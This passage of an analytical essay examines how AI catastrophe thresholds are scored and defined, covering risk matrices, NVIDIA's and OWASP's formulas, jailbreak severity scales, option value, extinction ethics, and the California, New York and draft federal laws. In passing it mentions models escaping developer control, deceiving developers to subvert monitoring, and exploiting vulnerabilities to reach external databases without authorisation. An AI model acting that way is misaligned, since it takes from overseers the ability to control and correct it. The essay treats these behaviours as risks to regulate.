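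The results also assume that the true size of a risk is its probability times its consequence. A regulator who deliberately gives large disasters extra weight might choose a colouring that breaks Cox's requirements. This isn't illogical, provided the regulator states the preference and doesn't present the matrix as a summary of expected harm.

### Risk priority numbers

Engineers ran into similar problems with failure mode and effects analysis, a method of listing the ways a product can fail and deciding which to fix first. They traditionally rate each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect in time, then multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

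The main criticism of multiplying the three ratings is that it treats ranks as quantities. Only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as scores, and none of those lie between 900 and 1,000. Raising the detection rating from 9 to 10 adds 100 points if the other two ratings are 10, but only one point if they are both 1. Very different failures can also get the same score. A fatal brake failure that almost never happens might be rated 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 5 for detection, which gives 50. A rattling door might be rated 2 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 5 for detection, which also gives 50.

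Teams that must act when a score exceeds a fixed number are tempted to lower one rating by a point to stay under it. In 2019 the American and German car industry associations replaced the multiplied score in their joint handbook with a lookup table that puts severity first. The table still combines the ratings, but its designers could examine and debate each combination instead of relying on multiplication.

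### The case for keeping simple scores

Defenders of matrices mostly give practical reasons. A matrix gives everyone in a workshop the same vocabulary, keeps the discussion focused and displays dozens of risks on one page. Discussing where to place a risk may be more useful than the placement itself. Few organisations have the time or data for a quantitative study of every risk, so a rough sort helps them decide where to start.

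This is a good defence if the scores are clearly defined and someone follows them up. In a comment on the Eight to Late post, Glen Alleman, an engineer on a crewed spaceflight programme, described a system that met both conditions. His programme defined the five levels of each axis in engineering terms specific to each class of risk, such as propulsion. A board gathered data on every active risk, and its assessment led to scheduled work to reduce those risks. A spacecraft also carries a known number of people, so the severity scale has a natural upper limit.

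Alleman also objected to the usual multiplication of probability by impact, because both are uncertain and should be distributions instead of single numbers. Using single numbers can change the result greatly for AI. Suppose a model is equally likely to be weak, with a 0.01% annual chance of causing 1,000 deaths, or strong, with a 1% annual chance of causing a billion. Multiplying the average probability by the average number of deaths gives about 2.5 million expected deaths a year. Calculating the expected deaths in each case and then averaging gives 5 million, which is higher because the harm is both more likely and larger if the model is strong.

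The argument that matrices are useful for triage is weaker for rare catastrophes. Triage works when someone later re-examines the risks that the first sort got wrong. A catastrophe in the bottom row goes to the end of the queue, so it may never receive the analysis that would have corrected its rating.

### Scored composites in AI

Most AI developers don't use scores like these to set their main limits. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of twelve company policies. The chip maker NVIDIA was one of the three exceptions and has the most explicit scoring formula.

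*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's two-stage process. In the first stage, assessors rate a model from 1 to 5 for intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and take the highest rating. A frontier model gets a 5 because it has a wide variety of undefined capabilities. It then needs a detailed assessment and approval from an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee. NVIDIA can lower the rating by technically restricting the model to the conditions in which it was tested. The company said at the time that it was not developing frontier models, but that the process could handle them.

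In the second stage, assessors score each hazard from 1 to 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency scores range from 1 for "very low probability" to 4 for "high probability". The other four factors each score 0.5, 1 or 2, with 2 for hazards that are permanent, instantaneous, latent or random. A very improbable hazard can score at most 16 (1 × 4 × 4), a quarter of the maximum. A high-probability hazard that is intermittent, rapid, hard to detect and uniform also scores 16 (4 × 2 × 2). The lowest frequency level has no numerical limit, so one chance in a trillion counts the same as any other "very low" probability.

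The formula also has no term for how many people are harmed or how badly. Its severity component measures only duration and speed of onset, so the sudden, permanent loss of one user's photographs scores as high for severity as the sudden death of a billion people. A catastrophe that builds gradually would score lower than either.

Simkin and colleagues want engineers to use these scores to compare relative levels of risk across models and kinds of risk when choosing between safeguards. They consider the exact size of an individual risk uninformative. In their sample record, blocking toxic prompts and two other controls reduce a disinformation risk from 49 to 5. The published formula can't produce 49 (the nearest possible score is 48), so the record is probably just a template. The missing dimensions may not matter much when choosing between those controls, but they would matter a lot when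 comparing the disinformation score with one for a biological attack. NVIDIA has some protection against this, because the committee has to approve a frontier model's detailed assessment even if every hazard in it scores low, and assessors also test for extreme but plausible scenarios.

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System has a narrower job. It comes from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, and helps security teams decide which flaws in AI agents to fix first. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The score starts from a flaw's rating on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, a widely used scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of software flaws. It then adds an amount for the features of the agent that could make the flaw more dangerous:

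Score = (*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

Here *B* is the CVSS rating. *F* is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, access to tools and memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. *M* is 1 if there are no effective mitigations and falls to 0.67 if the mitigations are strong. For example, suppose a flaw has a CVSS rating of 2.1 and the agent's factors add up to 6.5. If someone has demonstrated an exploit and there are no mitigations, the flaw scores 7.1, which moves it from "low" to "high". OWASP advises a team with a result like this to restrict the agent, because patching the flaw alone would barely reduce the risk.

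The score can't exceed 10, so it can't distinguish a disaster for one company from a disaster for a whole country. With strong mitigations it can't exceed 6.7, which is only "medium", however severe the harm would be if those mitigations failed. An attack that nobody has yet demonstrated adds about half as much to the score as one that somebody has. These would be poor choices for a limit on unprecedented catastrophes, though they are reasonable for a repair queue, since a team will fix its critical flaws first anyway and should start with the ones attackers are using.

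OWASP warns users that the scores are ordinal and tells them never to average scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent. The formula nevertheless adds ten three-level ratings, some of which overlap. An agent gets full marks for contextual awareness only if broad signals from its environment drive "autonomous decisions", so an autonomous agent may well get points for both context and autonomy.

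*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review that followed a workshop with 22 experts, argues that existing cybersecurity frameworks such as CVSS can't trace how a particular AI capability opens a path to an attack. The frameworks also assume human attackers whose abilities change fairly slowly. One alternative the review discusses is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each step depends on the steps before it. This makes explicit the correlations that a sum of scores hides. But building one requires many probability estimates, which experts find hard to calibrate.

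The newest composite score is for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system in November 2026. The system grades a jailbreak by its scope, how easy it is to deploy and the capabilities an attacker gains from it. These criteria closely resemble those in an earlier draft rubric that Anthropic published for cybersecurity jailbreaks. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic was developing that rubric with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

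Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity has four axes: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can discover it. Assessors add the scores and convert the total into a level from 0 to 4. The scale is meant to let developers and governments discuss a jailbreak's severity in consistent terms, so it measures one route to misuse rather than the probability of a catastrophe. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Adding the scores makes sense if each point on an axis also multiplies the danger, as with logarithms.

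The draft also departs from simple addition in two ways. First, if a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, it gets level 0 and the scoring stops. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have been severe, but one that does so today adds nothing, because every scanner detects it.

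The other departure matters more for rare catastrophes. Assessors can raise the level that the sum produces but not lower it. A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth, and one that takes months of specialist work to find can score 0 for discoverability. A jailbreak with both traits could have a modest total even if it exposed a critical flaw in software that much of the world runs. The draft lists discovering such a flaw as a reason to raise the level, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. This lets assessors correct for low scores on two axes, but it depends on them noticing the problem and will sometimes make a jailbreak look worse than it is.

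## What do irreversibility, duration and reach add to a measure of risk?

An assessor who averages scores for severity, duration, reach and irreversibility counts the size of a disaster several times. To avoid that, the assessor has to decide which of these dimensions severity already includes. It usually includes duration and reach. It also includes part of irreversibility, because a permanent harm lasts longer than a temporary one, but irreversibility also takes away the chance to learn from a mistake and correct it.

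### Duration and reach as parts of severity

Suppose a faulty AI system leaves 1,000 people in chronic pain for ten years. That makes 10,000 person-years of pain, the same as 10,000 people in pain for one year. If the assessor judges a year of this pain to be a fifth as bad as losing a year of life, the total equals 2,000 lost years of life, or about 50 deaths among people who would otherwise have lived another 40 years. Health economists compare diseases in much the same way. The calculation already includes intensity, duration and reach, so there is no reason to score them again.

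If a measure of risk multiplies people by years, enough tiny harms will outweigh a death. If an hour's headache is a tenth as bad as losing an hour of life, about 3.5 million of these headaches are as bad as a death that comes 40 years early. A regulator who rejects that conclusion can ignore harms below some level of intensity, or count them separately. The problem hardly matters for a rare catastrophe, which would usually harm each of its victims severely.

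### What counts as irreversible?

In the literal sense, almost everything is irreversible, because time runs only one way. The legal scholar Sunstein observed in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can't get the afternoon back. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too, but it doesn't call for special precautions. Every death is permanent, so Sunstein treats the irreversibility of pollution that would kill 200 people as just part of how serious it is. An assessor who has already counted the 200 deaths shouldn't add points for irreversibility.

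A regulator may still be able to stop a harm that is irreversible for its victim. If an AI system that sets medicine doses kills a patient, the patient can't recover, but the regulator can recall the system and prevent the next death. If a model copies itself onto computers that its developer can't reach, a recall may be impossible. A threshold needs to capture this second kind of irreversibility separately, because the number of deaths so far doesn't show whether anyone can stop the harm.

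Irreversibility is a matter of degree. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* defines reversibility as how far an effect would fade if people stopped sustaining it, or could be undone if they tried. A rumour spread by an AI system might fade by itself, while a stolen model would remain usable until someone deleted every copy.

### The value of keeping an option open

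Economists worked out in the 1970s why an irreversible choice deserves extra caution. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. If the authorities preserve the forest this year, they can still allow logging next year, but once it is logged, they can't go back and preserve it. So when they don't yet know what the forest is worth, it is worth giving up some income to wait and find out. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result for a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. He showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often. Economists call the benefit of waiting in such cases option value.

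The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI system. Suppose a developer has a system with a 5% chance of being harmful. Deploying it now gains 10, in any unit of benefit, if it is safe. Waiting a year reduces the gain to 8, but the developer then knows whether the system is safe and deploys it only if it is. If a deployed system turns out to be harmful, the loss is 20 if the developer can withdraw it and 100 if nobody can. The expected values are:

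| | Deploy now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can withdraw the system | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 | 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 |
| Nobody can withdraw the system | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 | 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 |

When both systems have a 5% chance of harm, the developer should deploy the one it can withdraw and wait with the one it can't. Comparing expected benefits with expected harm would miss this difference, because even the irreversible deployment has a positive value of 4.5. Waiting becomes better once the chance of harm exceeds about 9% for the first system and about 2% for the second. A regulator could therefore account for irreversibility by lowering the acceptable probability of harm for irreversible deployments, without scoring irreversibility separately.

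This result depends on the size of the loss, since waiting is better whenever the loss exceeds 38. The loss is so large because the harm is irreversible, and nobody can stop it once it starts. Irreversibility also gives the developer a reason to compare deployment with waiting, because a release can't be undone, while a developer who waits can still deploy later.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If *A* is the value of deploying next year and never deploying is worth 0, then:

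Option value = E[max(*A*, 0)] − max(E[*A*], 0)

E is the probability-weighted average. In the first term, the developer learns the truth and then picks the better option, while in the second it must choose using averages. For the system that nobody can withdraw, the first term is 7.6. The second is 2.6, because deploying late without new information is worth 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 100. The information is therefore worth 5. Delay alone lowers the value of deploying by 1.9 (4.5 − 2.6), so waiting is better by 3.1.

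Option value is never negative, because someone who learns the truth can always do what they would have done without it. Fisher's result also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so a developer who cares only about average outcomes should still wait here.

### Does waiting bring information?

The argument for waiting depends on the developer learning something during the year. If it would learn nothing, waiting is worth 2.6 and deploying now is worth 4.5, so it should deploy now even though deployment is irreversible. Even imperfect tests would justify the delay if they never flagged a safe system as harmful and caught a harmful one at least 38% of the time.

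Economists who have applied this idea to AI disagree about how society learns about the technology's risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that it learns as time passes, regardless of how many people use the technology. In their model, some industries that have adopted AI can't give it up if a disaster strikes, so industries should adopt it gradually to limit how many get stuck. Faster improvement can justify slower adoption, because more capable AI can do more damage.

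Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms are discovered only through use, and that more use makes discovery more likely. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, that there is a 30% chance it also does damage of 30 in each, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If society can undo adoption, his model favours full adoption at once. If it can't, the best level is about 59%, which allows some learning about harms without committing everyone. Irreversibility still calls for caution in this model, but not for complete delay, which would prevent any learning.

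Neither way of learning works well for a rare catastrophe. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI is a technology that leads to disaster and, if it is, a 1% chance each year that the disaster happens. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's updating rule, a year without a disaster lowers the 5% only to about 4.95%. Using the technology may reveal the danger sooner, but perhaps only by causing the catastrophe.

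Most of the useful information would therefore have to come from research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that can divide its computing power between customers, more capable models and safety research. In the model, a pause produces no safety knowledge if all the computing power goes to customers. In the paper's main scenario, a developer that puts everything into safety research halves the danger about every 2.9 months, but that figure comes from forecasters' judgements, and nobody has measured how much protection such research provides. A pause also doesn't remove the danger from models already in use. If they had a 1% chance of causing a loss of 100 during the year, the value of waiting in the worked case would fall from about 7.6 to 6.6.

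A limited trial is a possible compromise. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, finds that a company can learn about its own use of the technology from a pilot, without committing fully, but not from waiting. For AI safety, this works only if the trial is reversible. A hospital can test a diagnostic system on 100 patients and stop, but even a small trial of whether a model would escape its developer's control is safe only in an environment the model can't escape from.

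### Irreversible losses from delay

Delay can also cause permanent losses. If an AI system would speed up the discovery of a drug, some patients will die during the year the developer waits. Sunstein makes the same point about climate policy: greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, but money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered either, and replacing coal with nuclear power creates other irreversible risks. A rule against irreversible harm can therefore forbid both acting and waiting, unless someone compares the size and likelihood of the losses on each side. In the worked case, if a year's delay reduced the gain to 4 instead of 8, waiting would be worth 3.8, so the developer should deploy even the system that nobody can withdraw.

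Option value may also matter less than the basic estimate of the harm. The OECD's chapter *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, which found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but that option value mattered considerably less than working out what the forest was worth in the first place. Similarly, a better estimate of a rare catastrophe's size or probability could easily change a decision more than an allowance for flexibility.

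Flexibility is also sometimes undesirable. Sunstein compares some rules to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens. A regulator who expects heavy pressure to approve a future model might prefer a limit that is hard to change, even if that means being unable to relax it when new evidence justifies doing so.

### Losses with no substitute

Option value covers only part of what people mean by irreversible. Sunstein argues that people object to the extinction of a species partly because it is unique, and neither money nor another species can replace it. He says that putting such things on the same scale as everything else misrepresents why they matter. He doesn't conclude that they are infinitely valuable, since people still limit what they spend to protect them.

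This matters for AI because some catastrophes might kill few people. Suppose humans permanently lost control over their governments to AI systems that kept everyone fed and healthy. A scale based on deaths or lost years of life would give this outcome a low score. Extra weight for irreversibility would help only if the assessor had first recognised the loss of self-government as a severe harm. A threshold specifically for this outcome would work better, although someone would still have to decide what probability of it is acceptable. Sunstein admits that this idea of irreversibility doesn't lead to a particular rule.

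### One person's risk and everyone's

Individual risk is the probability that a particular person comes to harm, so a limit on it alone ignores reach. Collective risk also depends on how many people are exposed and whether they would be harmed together. If an AI system gives each person exposed to it a one-in-10,000 chance of death per year, the individual risk is the same whether 1,000 people or 8 billion are exposed, but the expected number of deaths rises from 0.1 to 800,000 a year.

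Expected deaths account for reach, but they are the same whether people die separately or all at once. Someone who considers only each person's chance of dying has no reason to prefer either pattern, and some people might choose the single event because it will probably never happen.

A single event that kills many people is arguably worse than the same number of separate deaths, because a group can lose things that its members can't lose one at a time. If 1% of a country's people die, the rest still have its language, its records and most of its doctors and engineers. The loss per death probably rises as fewer people remain to keep these going. A regulator who accepts this argument can set stricter limits for events with many deaths. Some safety regulators do this with a curve that shows how often events with a given number of deaths are acceptable.

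Joint harm is a particular concern with AI because every copy of a model shares the same flaws, so many copies could fail on the same day. Aircraft of the same type also share design flaws, but they tend to crash one at a time, so regulators can ground the others.

A composite threshold can't reflect the scale of a harm if it only records whether more than one person is affected, as the European Parliament's "plurality of persons" does. Giving more points for a "yes" doesn't help, because harms to 8,000 people and to 8 billion would get the same points. The assessor needs to record the number of people affected, and preferably their share of the population as well, because ten thousand deaths would be a small fraction of a large country but could be the whole population of a small island.

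### Is extinction far worse than almost everyone dying?

A scale that counts deaths has a maximum, the number of people alive. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gave the best-known argument for going beyond it. He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people see it the other way around.

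Parfit's reason was the future that extinction would prevent. If only deaths counted, he would be wrong, because a war that killed 99% of the 8 billion people alive would kill 7.92 billion, and one that killed everyone would kill only 80 million more. But civilisation began a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, so nearly all of human history may still be to come. Utilitarians would regret the loss of the happiness that future people would have had. People who care more about science, art and progress towards a just society could also agree with Parfit, because the greatest achievements might lie ahead.

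Others accept the facts but deny that they make extinction worse. On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist, so they lose nothing. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) defends a related position based on contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that only the suffering, death and psychological trauma of existing people can make extinction wrong. Preventing future births and losing civilisation don't make it wrong in themselves. On her view, a catastrophe that killed everyone would still be terrible, but if humanity died out peacefully because people chose not to have children, that might wrong nobody.

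There are two main replies. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2020) argues that possible future people can have claims on us because existence can be good for them. Parfit's own reply starts from the fact that large policies affect who is born. Suppose a country chooses a risky form of nuclear energy, and an accident kills thousands of people several centuries later. Under a safer policy, different couples would have met and had children at different times, so the victims would never have existed. If their lives were worth living, the risky policy wasn't worse for them, yet it still seems wrong, and the person-affecting principle can't easily explain why.

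This reply weakens the person-affecting view without establishing the alternative. Parfit admitted that he hadn't found a theory that solved this problem and avoided other unacceptable conclusions. If future lives simply add value, for example, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members all live very well. Most people also don't think a couple who decide against a third child have made the world worse. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, reports that most theorists still consider extinction the worst practically possible outcome, although it is hard to say why.

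The two views need very different scales. Suppose that without a catastrophe, 100 million people would be born each year for the next million years, or 100 trillion in total. This table gives the base-10 logarithm of the expected number of lives lost, so each extra point means ten times as many:

| Whose lives count | 99% die and humanity recovers | 99% die, with a 10% chance of no recovery | Everyone dies |
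|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| People alive now and in future | 9.9 | 13.0 | 14.0 |

If only existing people count, the scale can stop at 9.9, and a limit for extinction needs to be only slightly stricter than one for the death of 99%. If future people count equally, the scale has to continue for at least another four points. The middle column also qualifies Parfit's comparison, because the gap between the two wars is enormous only if the survivors are almost certain to recover. Otherwise, the war that kills 99% causes much of the same loss.

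Estimates of the gap vary widely. Rendall's paper on population ethics cites one that extinction would be about a million times worse than the death of 99% of humanity. It also cites Richard Posner, a judge who wrote about catastrophic risk and in 2004 valued human extinction "very conservatively" at $600 trillion. That figure is low even if future people don't count, because it comes to less than $100,000 for each person then alive, while US agencies value preventing one death at several million dollars.

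A regulator who can't settle whether future lives matter could still apply the reasoning behind option value. If humanity survives, people can keep studying the question and act on the answer, whereas extinction would make a mistake permanent. This is a reason to give future people some weight, but it doesn't determine how much.

Suppose a regulator accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths a year from an activity. The annual probability of extinction must then stay below one in 8 million if only existing people count, or below one in 100 billion if the 100 trillion future people count equally. Nobody can currently estimate an AI risk precisely enough to tell whether it falls between those two limits. But the Anthropic researcher's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction, even spread over 50 years, would be about 16,000 times the higher limit.

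## What happens when a risk must meet every condition on a list?

Instead of scoring risks, lawmakers and companies can list several conditions and count a risk only if it meets all of them. California, New York and OpenAI all use checklists of this kind. Each condition has a yes-or-no answer, so a risk that fails one doesn't count, whether it would kill a hundred people or everyone.

Each extra condition is another chance to miss a real danger. Suppose a risk meets five conditions, and an assessor recognises each of them 90% of the time, independently of the others. The assessor will recognise all five only about 59% of the time (0.9^5). With ten conditions, the figure falls to 35%. To catch 90% of such risks with five conditions, the assessor would have to recognise each one about 98% of the time. Real mistakes are rarely independent, since someone who finds a scenario far-fetched will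 probably doubt several conditions at once. If the mistakes always occurred together, the assessor would catch 90% of the risks, so the true figure for five conditions is probably between 59% and 90%.

Requiring every condition does produce few false alarms. If a risk meets none of the five conditions and the assessor wrongly answers yes to each one 10% of the time, independently, all five answers will be yes only once in 100,000 assessments. That is valuable when a false alarm does serious damage, for instance by taking a useful product off the market. But when meeting the threshold only obliges a company to write a plan, missing a catastrophe is a much worse mistake than a false alarm.

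Conditions joined by "or" have the opposite effect. If a risk meets three alternatives and any one of them is enough, the same assessor misses it only one time in 1,000.

### California's five conditions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. Large developers must publish a frontier safety framework and explain in it how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. To count as catastrophic, a risk has to meet five conditions:

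- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- A developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
- The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Or it acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

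The legislature did not specify how probable a risk must be to count as "foreseeable and material". The rare catastrophe in the scoring example, a one-in-10,000 annual chance of a billion deaths, is material if judged by expected harm, but a developer that looked only at likelihood could call it immaterial. "Foreseeable" probably covers a model that escapes human control, because experts have written about that for years, but it may not cover a disaster that nobody has thought of.

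The material contribution condition is fairly easy to meet because the model doesn't have to be the main cause. A catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic can therefore meet it, even though the pandemic also requires a laboratory and someone willing to release the virus.

The single-incident condition is stricter. If a model carries out 1,000 separate thefts of $2 million each, the total loss is $2 billion, but no single theft comes near the floor. A prosecutor could argue that the whole campaign was one incident, but that argument would be much harder to make for a slow catastrophe. If people handed more and more decisions to AI systems over several decades, until they could no longer take them back, there might be no event that counts as an incident.

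The third condition covers only deaths, serious injuries and property damage. The earlier example, in which AI systems permanently take over governments but keep everyone fed and healthy, could therefore fail to meet it, even though the systems would have evaded human control.

The three pathways also leave gaps between them. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If criminals direct a model step by step in an attack on a power grid and hundreds of hospital patients die, the risk may fall outside the definition, although the same attack by the model alone would count. In that case, the criminals would face prosecution under other laws, but this law wouldn't require the developer to plan for the attack. The list also omits accidental errors by a supervised model, such as bad advice to the operators of a dam.

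The legislature made three exceptions. A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that is already public in a substantially similar form, from lawful federal government activity, or from the model combined with other software when the model didn't materially contribute to the risk. The exception for public information makes sense for a single fact from a textbook, but it is harder to apply when a model gathers steps from hundreds of papers into one clear procedure, because only the individual steps were already public.

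Some of these limits came late. By September 2025, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill's sponsors had narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the computing threshold, merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk", and added exemptions, including the one for information. Most of these changes added another way for a risk to fall outside the law. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may also pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that this might require further legislation.

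### A floor of 50 people

A severity floor is the smallest harm that a definition counts as catastrophic. An earlier version of SB 53, considered by the California Assembly, set the floor at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final law also covers smaller events. New York also lowered the floor in its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gave that floor as 100 deaths or $1 billion. Amendments later lowered it to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

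A lower floor means that more incidents qualify. If we assume, purely for illustration, that incidents ten times as deadly are ten times as rare, lowering the floor from 100 people to 50 doubles the number that qualify. This gives the authorities more to learn from, and a small disaster may expose a fault that could later cause a large one.

However, half of the incidents above the new floor would harm fewer than 100 people, and only about one in 20 million would harm a billion. All of them count as "catastrophic", so an event with 51 casualties is in the same class as the extinction of 8 billion people, which is about 160 million times larger. A developer could comply by preparing carefully for the typical case, just above the floor, and doing little about the extreme one.

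The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amended act, allows developers to use "multiple-tiered thresholds" when they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. In its findings, the legislature also hoped that developers would take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". A developer could therefore add a separate tier with stricter safeguards for harms above a million deaths, but it is not required to.

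A rare catastrophe easily exceeds a minimum of 50 or 100 deaths. If a checklist excludes one, another condition is probably the reason.

### What New York requires

New York's governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's definition of catastrophic risk has the same five conditions and the same exceptions as California's.

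The two states differ more in how quickly developers must report incidents. California allows 15 days after discovery and New York 72 hours, though both require a report within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. New York's list of "critical safety incidents" is easier to satisfy than the definition of catastrophic risk. A single injury is enough if it results from loss of control over a model or from theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

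If a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, the developer must report it even if no one is injured. For rare catastrophes, this may be the most useful rule in the act, because it can provide a warning before any harm occurs. But the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", so every condition on the list still applies. A developer that thinks the worst outcome would be gradual could conclude that it has nothing to report.

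### How California is carrying out its law

California's approach depends on evidence that companies produce. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that lawmakers who act too early may lock in policies that don't work, but waiting may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 therefore leaves it to developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims.

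Singer and colleagues list several important choices about this system that remained open more than a year after the governor signed the law: which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. They expect early decisions to shape how California manages risk for years. The decisions may also matter elsewhere, since Illinois and New York have already adopted similar frameworks.

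The report also shows why a definition built around 50 casualties isn't enough on its own. Since SB 53 passed, models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. An intrusion like this can be an important warning even if nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

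They also want the state to respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and may then improve very quickly. This is not one of SB 53's three pathways, so a model that improved itself would meet the definition only through what it might do afterwards, such as escaping its developer's control. By then there could be much less time to respond.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

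In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill borrowed California's severity floor for a different purpose. California requires developers to plan for risks above the floor, while the draft uses the floor to limit when the government could block a model.

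| | California and New York | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Foreseeable and material | Foreseeable and imminent |
| Severity floor | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Pathways | Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or crimes, evading control | Bioweapons, cyberattacks, escaping the developer's control |
| If a risk qualifies | The developer must assess it, reduce it and report on it | The Commerce Department can ask a federal court to block the model |

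The most important change for a rare catastrophe is the word "imminent". Suppose a model has a 2% chance each year of escaping control and killing a billion people. That is 20 million expected deaths a year, but the chance in any month is only about 0.17%. The department would struggle to persuade a judge that the disaster was imminent. It might argue that the danger begins on release, even if the harm may come years later. If a court rejected that argument, the government could act against a likely accident with 60 casualties but not against this model.

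The procedure would also make it harder to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings, and that the court would not have to defer to either the department or the evaluator. The judge would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not also require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

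Hashim also criticises the draft as rigid. It would override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, yet the Commerce Department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model. If the list of conditions excluded a serious danger, only Congress could correct it. He considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two House members introduced in July 2026.

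Anthropic has partly conceded the point about the threshold. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, wrote that the threshold came directly from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". He also argued that it wouldn't remove a company's liability or limit the government's other powers. He compared the draft's approach to blocking models to the emergency procedures for workplace and chemical hazards, and said a power to halt models needs protection against abuse.

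Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this response and rejects the comparison. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argues that workplace and chemical hazards are ordinary dangers, where a regulator can weigh harms against benefits, while some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He would let the government take a model down first and argue about it in court afterwards. This follows the logic of option value, since a model blocked by mistake can return to the market but an escaped one may be impossible to recall. However, officials could use the power, or threaten to, for political reasons, a danger Mowshowitz also takes seriously.

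### OpenAI's five criteria

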